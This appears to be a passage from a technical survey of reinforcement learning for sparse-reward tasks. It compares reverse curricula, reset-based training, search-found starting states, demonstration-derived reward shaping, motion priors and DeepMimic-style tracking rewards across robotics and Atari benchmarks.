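The idea goes back at least to Asada and colleagues, whose "learning from easy missions" started a learner close to the goal and then moved the start farther away, according to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020). In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa and colleagues automated this without demonstrations. Their algorithm takes random actions from the goal to reach nearby states and estimates how often the policy succeeds from each. It keeps the states where success is neither too rare nor too common and expands outwards from them. This needs only one example of the finished task, but random actions must be able to lead away from the goal and back, which isn't the case if, for example, a block can fall off the table.

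Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, started episodes from states in a recording of human play. In this video game, random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded 15 minutes of play, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500. Training episodes first started near the end of the recording. The researchers moved the starting point earlier whenever the agent matched or beat the demonstrator's score for the rest of the game in at least 20% of episodes.

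The final policy scored 74,500, compared with 41,098 for the best earlier method. It picked up extra diamonds and exploited a reappearing key that the demonstrators did not know about. On a puzzle much like the toy lock, the number of steps needed by a tabular version of the method grew with the square of the puzzle's length rather than exponentially.

The game itself took far more computation than the puzzle. Training used 50 billion frames and took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could not repeat the run to see how reliable it was. The policy's average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated a quarter of its actions. On two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall, Salimans and Chen found no settings that worked for the full curriculum. One difficulty is that the policy has to treat similar states alike, because it almost never arrives at exactly the state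 where an earlier stage of training began. This was harder in those two games.

*Backplay* (2018), published at about the same time, also built a curriculum from one demonstration, but fixed the schedule in advance for each task. Salimans and Chen also tried a fixed schedule, and report that adjusting the starting point to the policy's progress was crucial on difficult games.

### Choosing which states to start from

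A simpler option is to start every episode from a random moment in a random demonstration, with no curriculum. This should still solve the toy lock quickly. One episode in ten starts at the stage the policy is ready to learn, so learning takes at most about 500 episodes instead of 50. The number of wasted episodes grows with the length of the demonstration, though, and experiments with neural networks have found larger penalties than the toy lock would lead us to expect.

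Tao, Shukla and colleagues measured the penalty on ManiSkill2, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, in *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demo Efficiency* (2024). They gave the learner five demonstrations and counted the steps it took to succeed almost every time from each demonstration's first state, averaged over five runs.

| Choice of starting states | Steps needed |
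|---|---|
| Random moments from the demonstrations | more than 1,000,000 |
| One reverse curriculum shared by all demonstrations | 415,000 |
| A separate reverse curriculum for each demonstration | 335,000 |
| The same, with shorter episodes near the goal | 241,000 |

The core of RFCL is a separate curriculum for each demonstration. Demonstrations differ in where the objects start and how the demonstrator performs the task, so the policy may master one long before another. RFCL moves a demonstration's starting point earlier only after the policy succeeds several times in a row from that exact point. Episodes start there or slightly later, and RFCL samples demonstrations more often when the policy has made less progress on them.

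The shorter episodes reduce the time spent on failed attempts. An episode that starts at step $t$ of a $T$-step demonstration has a time limit of $1 + (T-t)/\varphi$ steps, where $\varphi$ reflects how much faster a good policy should be than the demonstrator. With $\varphi = 3$, an episode that starts at step 40 of 100 is limited to 21 steps.

At the end of the reverse curriculum, the policy succeeds only from starting positions like the demonstrated ones, but the real task may place the block anywhere on the table. RFCL therefore adds a forward curriculum, which samples a large set of the task's normal starting states and tracks the policy's recent success from each. It gives priority to states from which the policy sometimes succeeds, then to those from which it always fails, and lastly to those it has mastered. In a simulated maze, the area of reliable success first grew back along the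 demonstrated route and then spread outwards from it. The forward stage helped most when there were few demonstrations.

RFCL was the only method compared that solved all 21 main tasks with five demonstrations or fewer. Its lead over methods such as RLPD was large on ManiSkill2 and another benchmark of arm tasks, but small on the 24-joint hand. Tao's team also say that it solved some tasks that had not been solved with hand-written dense rewards. Both RFCL and RLPD draw half of each training batch from demonstrations, so RFCL's advantage over RLPD comes from its curricula rather than its access to that data.

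### Training only where the outcome is uncertain

*DemoStart* (Bauza, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced the moving start with a filter that selects states from which the policy sometimes succeeds. The policy controls a robot arm with a three-fingered hand and outputs 18 numbers per step. The system picks an ordered set of nine starting states, the first from the normal task and the others from successive parts of one demonstration. Beginning with the first state, it runs the current policy four times. If all four attempts fail, it moves on to the next state, which is usually easier. If all four succeed, it picks a new set of states. If the results are mixed, it runs 50 more episodes from that state and trains on those.

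For a policy that succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4$$

This is 88% at $p = 0.5$, 34% at $p = 0.1$ or $0.9$, and 4% at $p = 0.01$ or $0.99$. Training therefore concentrates on states from which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Because each line-up runs from early to late states, training also moves to earlier states as soon as the policy has some success there. Late states may include poor grasps that a skilled policy would never reach, and Bauza's team did not want the policy to spend time learning to recover from them.

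They tested the parts of the method on picking up a plug and inserting it into a socket, using 20 demonstrations:

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Sparse reward, normal starts | 0% |
| Random demonstrated states in 80% of episodes | 0% |
| The same, keeping only starts with at least one success | 0% |
| The same, keeping only starts with mixed results | 97.2% |
| Full DemoStart | 99.6% |
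| Hand-designed auxiliary rewards (SAC-X) | 99.2% |

The filter in the third row already removes hopeless starting states. Also removing starting states the policy had mastered made learning possible, presumably because easy episodes near the end of a demonstration had been crowding out useful ones. Random resets do not always work this badly, since they helped the block-stacking agent with its tallest towers.

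In simulation, SAC-X with hand-designed rewards did as well as DemoStart with demonstrations. Bauza's team then used each policy to train a second one that sees only camera images and joint readings. The second policy succeeded 99.0% of the time when it copied DemoStart but only 20.4% when it copied SAC-X, whose movements were jerky. On a real robot, the DemoStart version inserted the plug in 64% of attempts and the SAC-X version in 1%. A policy cloned from about 2,000 successful demonstrations on the real robot succeeded in 2%. Those demonstrations took 27 hours to collect, compared with half an hour for the 20 in simulation.

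The demonstrations were poor. People recorded them with simpler controls than the policy used, and none of the 20 showed the whole insertion task. Twelve began with the plug already upright, and the other eight showed only how to turn it upright. They would have been useless for behavior cloning, but starting episodes from states in both groups let the policy learn to join the two parts. On another task, putting a screwdriver in a cup, the policy took a median of 3.5 seconds, and the demonstrators took 93.2.

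The filter throws away most of the episodes it runs, so it needs a lot of computation. Mixed results can also come from randomness in the environment, in which case the agent has nothing to learn from them.

### One demonstration and an hour of training

*FlashRFCL* adapts RFCL to simulators that run about a thousand copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. It replaces the learning algorithm with FlashSAC, an off-policy algorithm built for this kind of simulation, and changes both curricula.

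The reverse stages work much as before, with the start moving back four steps at a time after ten successes in a row. RFCL does not begin its forward curriculum until the policy has worked back through every demonstration, so a single difficult one can hold up training indefinitely. FlashRFCL begins the forward curriculum as soon as the policy has mastered one demonstration. The percentage of episodes that start from demonstrated states equals the percentage of demonstrations not yet mastered, and recorded transitions make up half that percentage of each training batch. With four demonstrations and one mastered, 75% of episodes start from demonstrated states and 37.5% of each batch is recorded data. Both figures fall to zero by the end of the reverse stages. *DiscoDemo* (2026), a method for generating robot demonstrations, instead accepts nine successes in the last ten episodes and switches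 entirely to normal starts once the policy has mastered half of its 20 demonstrations.

With only one demonstration, the forward curriculum also faces sparse rewards, because the policy succeeds near one starting position and gets no reward from most others. To address this, FlashRFCL draws 102,400 candidate positions from the task's normal starts, sorts them by distance from the demonstrated start, and selects 1,024 for training. About half are chosen at random from the whole range. The rest come from layers around the demonstrated start, with fewer from each more distant layer, so some positions are always just beyond what the policy can already manage.

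The choice of selection method mattered most when few copies of the simulator ran in parallel. With only 16 copies, purely random selection often led to low success rates and failed completely on stacking cubes, while layered selection improved learning substantially. With 1,024 copies, the choice made less difference because some of the many random attempts were likely to succeed anyway. Another option for small set-ups is to begin with the demonstrated start and its closest neighbours, and admit any other position once the policy has succeeded from it.

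The test covered 14 sparse-reward tasks in ManiSkill3, the successor to Tao's benchmark. Eleven are tabletop tasks for an arm, such as inserting a peg from the side or pulling a cube with a tool. In the other three, a four-legged robot reaches a target, a humanoid places an apple in a bowl, and a humanoid moves a box. With one demonstration per task, average success came close to 100% within an hour on a graphics processor model released in 2018. None of the other methods, including RFCL and a version of RLPD rebuilt for fast simulation, reached that level in an hour, and they depended more on having several demonstrations.

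In another test, deleting the recorded actions and keeping only the states reduced performance only slightly. For these tasks, nearly all the benefit came from where episodes started, and little came from having recorded transitions in the replay buffer. Earlier experiments had not separated these two uses of demonstrations. Because the recorded actions can be left out, an operator can steer the gripper directly even though the policy learns to command individual joints.

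The compared methods all relied on demonstrations or saved states, so the experiment does not show how a well-tuned hand-written reward would have done on the same 14 tasks. It does show that a test for success and one recorded attempt can be enough human input.

### Useful starting states without a demonstrator

If demonstrations help mainly through the states they contain, a program might supply those states instead. Ota, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, used a motion planner for a six-joint arm working among obstacles. The planner finds a jerky but collision-free route to the goal, and some training episodes start at random points along it. Whenever the policy finds a better route, that route replaces the old one. But planners of this kind ignore the arm's dynamics, and many tasks involve contacts that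 are hard to plan.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, dispense with a route altogether. Their system, OmniReset, asks the user for an object to move, its goal positions and the region where the robot may operate. It then generates four types of starting state:

- The object lies somewhere on the table and the gripper is anywhere in the workspace, as in the normal task.
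- The object lies on the table with the gripper at or near a possible grasp, open or closed.
- The gripper holds the object at a random point in the air.
- The object is at or near its goal, for instance partly inserted in a hole, with the gripper touching it.

The program calculates 1,000 possible grasps for the object and finds near-goal positions by placing it at the goal and knocking it loose with small random forces. It discards states in which objects overlap or move unstably. Episodes start from all four types of state throughout training, with no schedule. The policy still succeeded first from states near the goal and later from the rest.

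The tasks included inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into a cabinet. For comparison, Yin's team gave 100 successful demonstrations to three other methods, which added a cloning term, a reward for following a demonstration, or a curriculum of demonstrated starts similar to DemoStart's. These made some progress when the objects always started in nearly the same place. With widely varied positions, they learned to finish the task from near the goal but seldom managed it from the beginning. OmniReset reached high success rates on every task:

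| | Peg | Table leg | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniReset in simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Image-based copy, simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Image-based copy, real robot | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
| Cloning 100 real demonstrations, real robot | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

The real-robot success rates include attempts in which the robot dropped the part and tried again, as long as nobody intervened. The robot inserted the peg on the first try only 22% of the time. The comparison with cloning is also uneven, because the image-based policies learned from 80,000 simulated episodes.

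These results show that demonstrations are not essential for finding good starting states. They do not show that a sparse reward is enough, because OmniReset's reward has other terms. Besides a reward of 1 for success, the robot gets up to 0.1 at every step for bringing the gripper close to the object and up to 0.1 for bringing the object close to its goal, as well as penalties for abrupt motion and unsafe states. The reaching term has the form

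$$0.1\left(1 - \tanh\frac{\lVert p_{\text{gripper}} - p_{\text{object}} \rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is ordinary reward shaping. Yin and colleagues used the same weights for every task and found that moderate changes to them hardly mattered, so the shaping took far less work than tuning a reward for each task. But the shaping terms may still be necessary even if their exact weights matter little.

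The resets also encode the human knowledge that moving an object involves reaching, touching, gripping and placing it. This knowledge applies to a broad class of tasks, whereas a demonstration covers only one. But the system moves only one rigid object to a target position, and Yin's team leave open whether the approach extends to two-armed robots and many-fingered hands, for which stable grasps are harder to compute. When they narrowed the range of grasps on the table-leg task, learning slowed and the success rate fell. Demonstrations avoid this problem because a person only has to grasp the object once, in any way that works.

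### Finding starting states by search

A learner can also discover the states itself, as long as the simulator lets it return to them. Go-Explore, from 2019, keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached. It repeatedly returns to one of them, explores from there and adds any new ones it finds. Random exploration then only has to get a little further each time, without finding the whole route again. Once the search finds a successful trajectory, that trajectory serves as the demonstration for a reverse curriculum, which trains a policy.

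Go-Explore relies on dividing observations into coarse cells to distinguish situations, and on searching in a deterministic version of the game. GowU, the method in Mhammedi and Cohan's *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), requires neither. It runs groups of simulators side by side, typically 32 to a group. Each simulator picks a random action, mostly holds it for a few steps, and then picks another. When one fails, for example by losing a life, it restarts as a copy of the leader, which is the simulator with the highest reward so far or, if several are tied, the one in the least familiar state. If all of them fail, they return to earlier points in their histories. The whole group also periodically moves to the leader's state.

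To measure how familiar a state is, GowU trains a neural network to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. The predictions are accurate for states the first network has often been trained on and poor for new ones. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed this measure, the search failed on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

| Game | Go-Explore policy | GowU search | Policy trained on GowU's trajectories |
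|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| *Pitfall* | 6,945 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| *Venture* | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

The games randomly repeated a quarter of the actions, which had reduced the score of Salimans and Chen's policy to 10,000 points. Their curriculum had also failed on *Pitfall*. Mhammedi and Cohan used ten trajectories per policy instead of one and, in these games, split each trajectory at its rewards so the policy could learn all the segments at once.

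GowU also solved three of the 24-joint hand tasks that on-policy learning had never solved from a sparse reward alone. It took a median of about 70,000 steps to find a successful way to move the ball, even though it chose actions at random. If only one combination of actions worked, as in the toy lock, the search would have taken impossibly long, so that assumption is badly wrong for this hand. The resulting policies, which take only images as input, succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts.

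The search on these tasks received an extra reward when the hand first touched the handle, hammer or ball, and it treated losing contact as a failure. The researchers removed this small amount of hand-written shaping before training the final policy. That training needed far more computation than the search, so a good human demonstration could save only the smaller part of the computation on tasks like these. It would save more where random search rarely makes progress, as in a large maze for a four-legged robot that took GowU 10 million steps on average.

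### Why PPO failed in one system and worked in others

The *FlashRFCL* team also tried their curricula with PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and it failed completely. They conclude that off-policy algorithms suit this approach best. Yet OmniReset uses PPO, and so do several systems with reverse curricula:

| Training with PPO | Starting states | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and Chen | One demonstration, in reverse | Game score | Beat the demonstrator |
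| Mhammedi and Cohan, hand tasks | Ten trajectories found by search, in reverse | Sparse | 95–100% success |
| *FlashRFCL* | One demonstration, in reverse, then varied starts | Sparse | Failed |
| Yin and colleagues, comparison method | 100 demonstrations, chosen by success rate | Not purely sparse | Little progress on varied starts |
| Yin and colleagues, OmniReset | Four programmed types | Success, distance and reaching | 90–95% on three tasks |

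The missing recorded actions do not explain PPO's failure, because FlashSAC succeeded even though it too could use the demonstration only for resets. The sparse reward alone does not explain it either, because Mhammedi and Cohan's policies learned from one.

The variety of starting states probably matters. The last two rows use the same algorithm, and the programmed resets did much better than states from 100 demonstrations. A single demonstration provides even less variety. Salimans and Chen also used only one, but their game always begins in the same state, so the policy never had to learn to start from anywhere else.

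Scale is another likely cause. If nearly all the episodes in a PPO batch fail, the few successes have little effect before PPO discards them, whereas an off-policy algorithm can learn from them repeatedly. Larger batches contain more successes. When Yin and colleagues reduced the number of parallel simulators, PPO still learned to finish the table-leg task from near the goal but not from the beginning. Their training took 8 to 24 hours on four modern processors, and Salimans and Chen used even more computation. FlashRFCL's successful runs took less than an hour.

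OmniReset's extra reward terms may also have helped, since they give PPO something to learn from in episodes that fail. No experiment has varied the resets, the reward and the scale one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. An engineer with few demonstrations and modest hardware has good reason to choose an off-policy algorithm, but the evidence does not show that PPO in general cannot learn from a sparse reward with resets.

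### When the world cannot restart midway

All these methods, except the simplest use of the planner, require resetting the environment to a chosen state, which generally takes a simulator. A technician can place a peg halfway into a hole, but cannot easily recreate the middle of a hammer swing with every joint moving at the right speed. Even in simulation, the recording has to contain the complete state, and a video or a log from a real robot seldom includes the exact forces and velocities.

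Policies trained with resets can still work on real robots, but how much their success rate drops depends on the task. DemoStart's plug-lifting policy kept nearly all of its success on hardware, while the success rate of its plug-insertion policy fell from 99% to 64%. The success rate of OmniReset's image-based drawer policy fell from 84% to 15%, partly because small control errors ruin the flip it relies on. Training on the real robot would avoid these losses, which come from the simulator's inaccuracies.

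*Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (Duan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the curriculum but drops the resets to intermediate states. Its method, Cago, starts each episode at the first state of a demonstration and gives the policy a later state from the same demonstration as its goal. To choose the goal, Cago counts how often the policy has come close to each demonstrated state. It finds the last state with enough visits, 100 for example, and picks a goal within a tenth of the demonstration's length on either side. If the policy can reliably reach step 80 of a 200-step demonstration, the goal lies between steps 60 and 100. Once the policy reaches the goal or runs out of time, a cloned policy takes over and explores further along the demonstrated route.

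The curriculum therefore runs forwards, which makes intermediate rewards necessary again. Cago gets them from a learned estimate of how many steps separate the current state from the goal. It also learns a model of the environment, trains its policy inside that model, and learns to predict, from a new starting position, what the finished task will look like.

Duan's team tested Cago on 11 simulated tasks with 10 or 20 demonstrations each, training every method eight times. Cago had the best final results on the hardest arm tasks and was the only main method in the comparison to reach high success on three ManiSkill tasks. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers always set the final state as the goal or advanced the goal on a fixed schedule, so adjusting to the policy's progress was essential, as with reverse curricula.

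Because Cago doesn't reset to later states in the demonstration, its policy must complete all the earlier steps of a task before it can practise the last one. Late steps therefore get little practice until the early ones are reliable. Cago still needs to restore the demonstration's first state. That is much easier on a real table than restoring a state in the middle of a movement, but all the experiments were in simulation.

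Starting an episode midway is easy for a language model because, as Mhammedi and Cohan point out, its state is just the text so far. Training can begin partway through a worked solution by restoring the text up to that point.

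## Rewards computed from demonstrations

A demonstration can also supply the intermediate rewards that an engineer would otherwise write by hand. These are added to the sparse reward for finishing the task, whereas cloning and resets don't change the task's reward.

How much harm a poor demonstration can do depends on the form of the extra reward. If the extra reward is potential-based, the best policy for the task stays the best. If it is given for behaving like the demonstrator, or for matching a recorded movement at each moment, a large enough weight can make imitation more rewarding than completing the task.

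### Potentials built from demonstrations

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, based a potential on how similar the learner's situation is to the demonstrated ones. They rescale every state variable to run from 0 to 1. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, they then find the most similar state in which the demonstrator took that same action:

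$$\Phi(s,a) = \max_{(s_d,\,a)\,\in\, D} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s - s_d \rVert^2}{2\sigma}\right)$$

The potential is 1 at a demonstrated state and action and falls towards 0 further away, at a rate set by $\sigma$.

One of their tasks, for which $\sigma = 0.2$, is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Suppose the nearest state in which the demonstrator pushed right is 0.2 away from the current state, and the nearest in which they pushed left is 0.6 away. The potential is $e^{-0.1} = 0.90$ for pushing right and $e^{-0.9} = 0.41$ for pushing left. If the critic starts with these values, the learner tries pushing right first. If the potentials are used to shape the reward instead, moving from a state-action pair with the lower potential to one with the higher adds about 0.5 to the reward, and moving back subtracts the same amount.

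A potential that depends on the action needs an extra step to keep its guarantee. Shaping lowers each learned value by the potential, which here is largest for the demonstrated action. If pushing right is worth 5.3 and pushing left 5.0, the critic learns 4.4 and 4.6 and wrongly ranks left above right. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the learner must therefore add the potential back to its final values, in this case 0.90 for right and 0.41 for left.

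On the pole task, a single demonstration of 128 steps made learning much faster, although 5% of its moves were random. Even two demonstrated steps were enough to convey a near-optimal policy. A decision tree trained to copy the demonstrator needed the longest demonstrations, of up to 4,096 steps, to do as well. With that much data the tree did better, because it averaged out the random moves while the potential rewarded the agent for copying them.

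Brys's team also tested the method on a version of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* with 12 possible actions. The demonstrators ranged from a weak learned policy that averaged 962 points to a near-optimal one that averaged 2,619, and a human averaged 1,924. Given one play-through by any of them, the learner with the potential did at least as well as the learners it was compared with, and usually learned faster. In this game the team used the potential only to set the critic's starting values, because also adding it to the reward gave worse results.

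Brys and colleagues say that the method still needs tuning. Reducing $\sigma$ from 0.2 to 0.02 would cut the potential for pushing right in the example from 0.90 to 0.37. Choosing $\sigma$ is harder when the state has many variables. With $\sigma$ at 0.2 and every variable off by 0.1, the potential is 0.90 for the pole task's four variables but 0.007 for 200 variables, about as many as a simulated humanoid has. With 200 variables, the learner would get almost no guidance unless it was already very close to the demonstration.

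Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the similarity search with a function fitted to all the demonstrations together. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and took the recovered reward as the potential. In a maze, this raised the total reward over all of training from about −152,000 to −94,000. In the first episode, however, the shaped learner did worse than the unshaped one, scoring −7,973 against −3,730.

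Their other version updated the potential during training and learned faster. It used a technique that converts any reward into a potential that changes over time. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reviews later work showing that this conversion can still change the optimal policy. The proposed remedy gradually reduces the shaping to zero by the end of training.

Potentials are now used on robots too. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses a model's estimate of progress through a manipulation task as a potential, in addition to a reward of 1 for success. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) derives a potential from a few demonstrations and applies the same kind of shaping to real-world tasks whose only other reward is a success signal.

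### Demonstrated states as goals

A flawed demonstration used through a potential can slow learning, but it cannot change the best policy. *D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2023) aims to make better use of a single demonstration that records only states and might not complete the task. At each step, the policy observes its own state and the next state in the demonstration, which serves as its current goal. The potential is the negative of the distance to that goal. The algorithm also uses hindsight relabelling to give the policy practice at reaching goals in general.

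They proved that this leaves the task's best policy unchanged. The task reward never depends on the displayed goal, so the best action in a given state is the same for every goal. A fully trained policy can therefore ignore a misleading goal. The goals only affect what the learner tries during training.

The tests used empty grids 10, 20 and 30 cells wide. The agent received a reward of −1 per step until it reached the far corner or 500 steps had passed. Three flawed demonstrations ended in the wrong cell, up to 6 steps from the goal on the smaller grids and up to 12 on the largest. D-Shape's average return over 30 runs reached the optimum with all of them.

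For comparison, Wang, Warnell and Stone also subtracted the weighted distance to the demonstrated state directly from the reward, instead of using it as a potential. With a well-chosen weight, the agent still reached the optimum, but more slowly. With a weight of 25, it settled on a worse policy. As a rough illustration of how this can happen, suppose the demonstration stops six cells short of the goal and its last state remains the target. Walking on to the goal then incurs $25 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 6) = 525$ in distance penalties. Waiting at the demonstration's last cell until time runs out lowers the return by less than 500, so waiting is the best policy. With a weight of 20, the walk incurs 420 in penalties and is still worth making if most of the episode remains.

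Most of D-Shape's advantage over ordinary Q-learning came from the potential, and the rest came from relabelling. Showing the policy the goals without the potential or relabelling did not help. The experiments favour the method, however, because the number of cells to the goal is essentially the true value function of an empty grid. The distance between two sets of a robot's joint angles is a much poorer guide to how hard it is to move from one to the other. The researchers expect that continuous tasks may need a learned representation of goals.

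### Matching the demonstrator's visits

A different approach rewards the learner for spending its time in the same states, and taking the same actions there, as the demonstrator. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, call their version POfD. It starts from the discounted count of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

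The learner then maximises its expected return $\eta(\pi)$ minus a penalty for the difference between its own visits and the demonstrator's:

$$\max_\pi\; \eta(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\, \rho_E)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and largest when they do not overlap. Unlike behaviour cloning, a penalty based on this divergence compares states as well as actions, so a learner that drifts from the demonstrated route can reduce the penalty by returning to it.

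Nobody can compute the divergence directly, since the demonstrator's distribution is known only through a few recordings. POfD estimates it with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrated ones. If $D(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner, the reward becomes

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \log D(s,a)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a pair that the discriminator confidently attributes to the learner ($D = 0.9$) receives a bonus of 0.01, while one it attributes to the demonstrator ($D = 0.1$) receives 0.23. Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator. Once the learner's visits match the demonstrator's, the discriminator can do no better than outputting $D = 0.5$, so every action receives the same bonus of 0.07.

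This bonus is not potential-based. If a better policy would go somewhere the demonstrator never went, the learner loses part of the bonus by following it, and whether the total return is still higher depends on $\lambda$. The bonus is also positive at every step, which encourages long episodes. That suits a walking robot that has to stay upright, but like the grip bonus in the lifting task, it can give stalling a higher return than finishing.

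Kang and colleagues prove that the demonstrations improve each update as long as the demonstrator's actions are better than the current policy's by some margin. That condition is plausible early in training but fails once the learner catches up. The learner still overtook the demonstrator in their experiments, which used simulated bodies that earned a reward of 1 each time they moved a set distance forward. They gave POfD a single recording of a half-trained policy. The table shows scores on the original dense reward and compares POfD with TRPO, a standard on-policy algorithm trained directly on that reward.

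| Body | Action dimension | Demonstration | TRPO, dense reward | POfD, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 794 | 3,571 | 3,652 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 1,828 | 4,463 | 4,771 |
| Walker | 6 | 1,701 | 6,717 | 7,687 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 2,800 | 9,575 | 9,823 |

With the sparse reward and no demonstration, TRPO made progress only on the half-cheetah, and only late in training. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which uses a discriminator but ignores the task reward, never did much better than the mediocre demonstrator. Combining one poor demonstration with the sparse reward worked about as well as using a dense reward. The 248-point lead on the humanoid means little because the scores there had a spread of about 2,000. The demonstrator had also learned from the dense reward, so these experiments still relied partly on hand-written shaping.

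Matching a demonstrator only makes sense if the demonstrator is doing something close to the task. In *Show Me the Way*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2021) instead learn a bonus from demonstrations of exploration, which captures how the demonstrator explores. Most curiosity bonuses encourage a learner to search everywhere, which is impossible in a large environment and mostly pointless, since a person can see that much of the behaviour is useless.

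### Motion priors

In animation and humanoid robotics, the usual form of distribution matching is the adversarial motion prior, from *AMP* (2021). A discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's movements from a collection of motion clips. In addition to its task reward, the policy receives a "style" reward for movements the discriminator can't tell from the clips. The policy learns during training which clips to follow and when, and can blend them, so nobody has to select a clip for each moment.

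Movement can look natural without being useful. In *FMP*, Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tennis swing that looks perfectly human but misses the ball because it is mistimed. They also object that an adversarial prior requires retraining the discriminator for every new policy.

Their alternative uses a generative model trained once on human motion. At every control step, it takes the robot's last 0.2 seconds of movement $x$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$, and lets the model remove the noise:

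$$x^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau\, x$$

The output is a similar movement that looks more like the human data, and the robot earns reward for being close to it. If $\tau$ is near 1, the output is the robot's own movement and the reward carries no information. If $\tau$ is near 0, the output is unrelated to the robot's movement. Cheng's team used values from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the task. In tennis, the model also receives the target and the time left until contact, so it can correct a swing that comes too early.

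The task reward in tennis applies only around the moment of contact. With the timed prior, one policy learned forehand and backhand strokes and transferred to a real humanoid robot. Neither the task reward alone nor the same kind of prior without information about the ball achieved this.

Jayanti, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026), in *HIGenNTO*, found a similar pattern when a simulated humanoid had to sit on a chair. They used 20 reference trajectories from a generative model of human motion, not from a person sitting down. A shaped task reward alone did not reliably get the robot to approach the chair, make contact and settle. An adversarial prior without information about the chair also failed to solve the problem. Giving the discriminator the robot's position relative to the chair helped substantially, but following the references directly reached high success in about a third as many training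 iterations. They ran each method only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Tracking a reference trajectory

A tracking reward compares the learner with one particular moment of one particular recording. Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMimic*, established the form that most later work follows. Their simulated characters learned flips, kicks, dances and rolls from motion-capture clips that mostly lasted between half a second and five seconds. The imitation reward has four terms:

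| Term | What it compares with the reference | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Orientation of every joint, in radians | 0.65 | $\exp(-2\sum \text{error}^2)$ |
| Velocity | Angular velocity of every joint | 0.10 | $\exp(-0.1\sum \text{error}^2)$ |
| End effectors | Position of hands and feet, in metres | 0.15 | $\exp(-40\sum \text{error}^2)$ |
| Centre of mass | Position of the body's centre of mass, in metres | 0.10 | $\exp(-10\,\text{error}^2)$ |

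Where there is also a task, such as kicking a target, the total reward is

$$r_t = 0.7\, r_t^{\text{imitation}} + 0.3\, r_t^{\text{task}}$$

If each of a humanoid's 12 joints is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the pose term is $e^{-0.24} = 0.79$. The policy also receives a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how far through the clip it should be.

A learner that follows the clip gets feedback at every step, long before it lands a flip or hits a target. In the toy lock, this removes the task length from the exponent, as curricula and resets do. Tracking can also remove the number of joints from the exponent, because the pose term adds up the errors of separate joints, so moving one joint correctly raises the reward even while the others are wrong. If the learner tries the options for one joint at a time, the search grows with $T \cdot k \cdot d$ instead of $T \cdot k^d$. With 24 joints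 and 5 options for each, it needs at most 120 attempts per step, whereas one stage of a reverse curriculum needed $6 \times 10^{16}$.

Real joints are less independent than this, since the body can still tip over when one leg is placed correctly but the other isn't. But the calculation suggests why tracking works for bodies with many joints. Peng's humanoid takes 36 action values per step, and a simulated dragon that learned to walk from an artist's animation takes 94.

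A clip can guide a learner that cannot reproduce it exactly. Peng's team copied a person's recorded joint angles onto a model of the Atlas robot, which weighs almost four times as much as their humanoid, and the Atlas model learned to run and do a backflip. The recording transferred to the new body even though policies trained on the humanoid scored almost nothing on Atlas. Using a clip of someone landing on flat ground, the humanoid also learned to jump down from a 2-metre ledge.

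### Early termination and reference starts

The tracking reward is dense but still has local optima. A character that has fallen over can receive part of the pose reward by imitating the limb movements while lying on the floor. Peng and colleagues therefore end the episode as soon as the torso or head touches the ground, so the character collects no further reward.

A backflip also has the familiar problem of late reward. A character that jumps but cannot land earns less reward than one that stays on the ground, so the policy learns not to jump. Peng's team start each episode from a random moment of the clip, sometimes in mid-air, so the policy practises the landing before it has mastered the take-off. The table shows the results without each of these measures, on a scale where 1 is perfect tracking.

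| Skill | Both measures | Always starting at the beginning | No early termination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spinning kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

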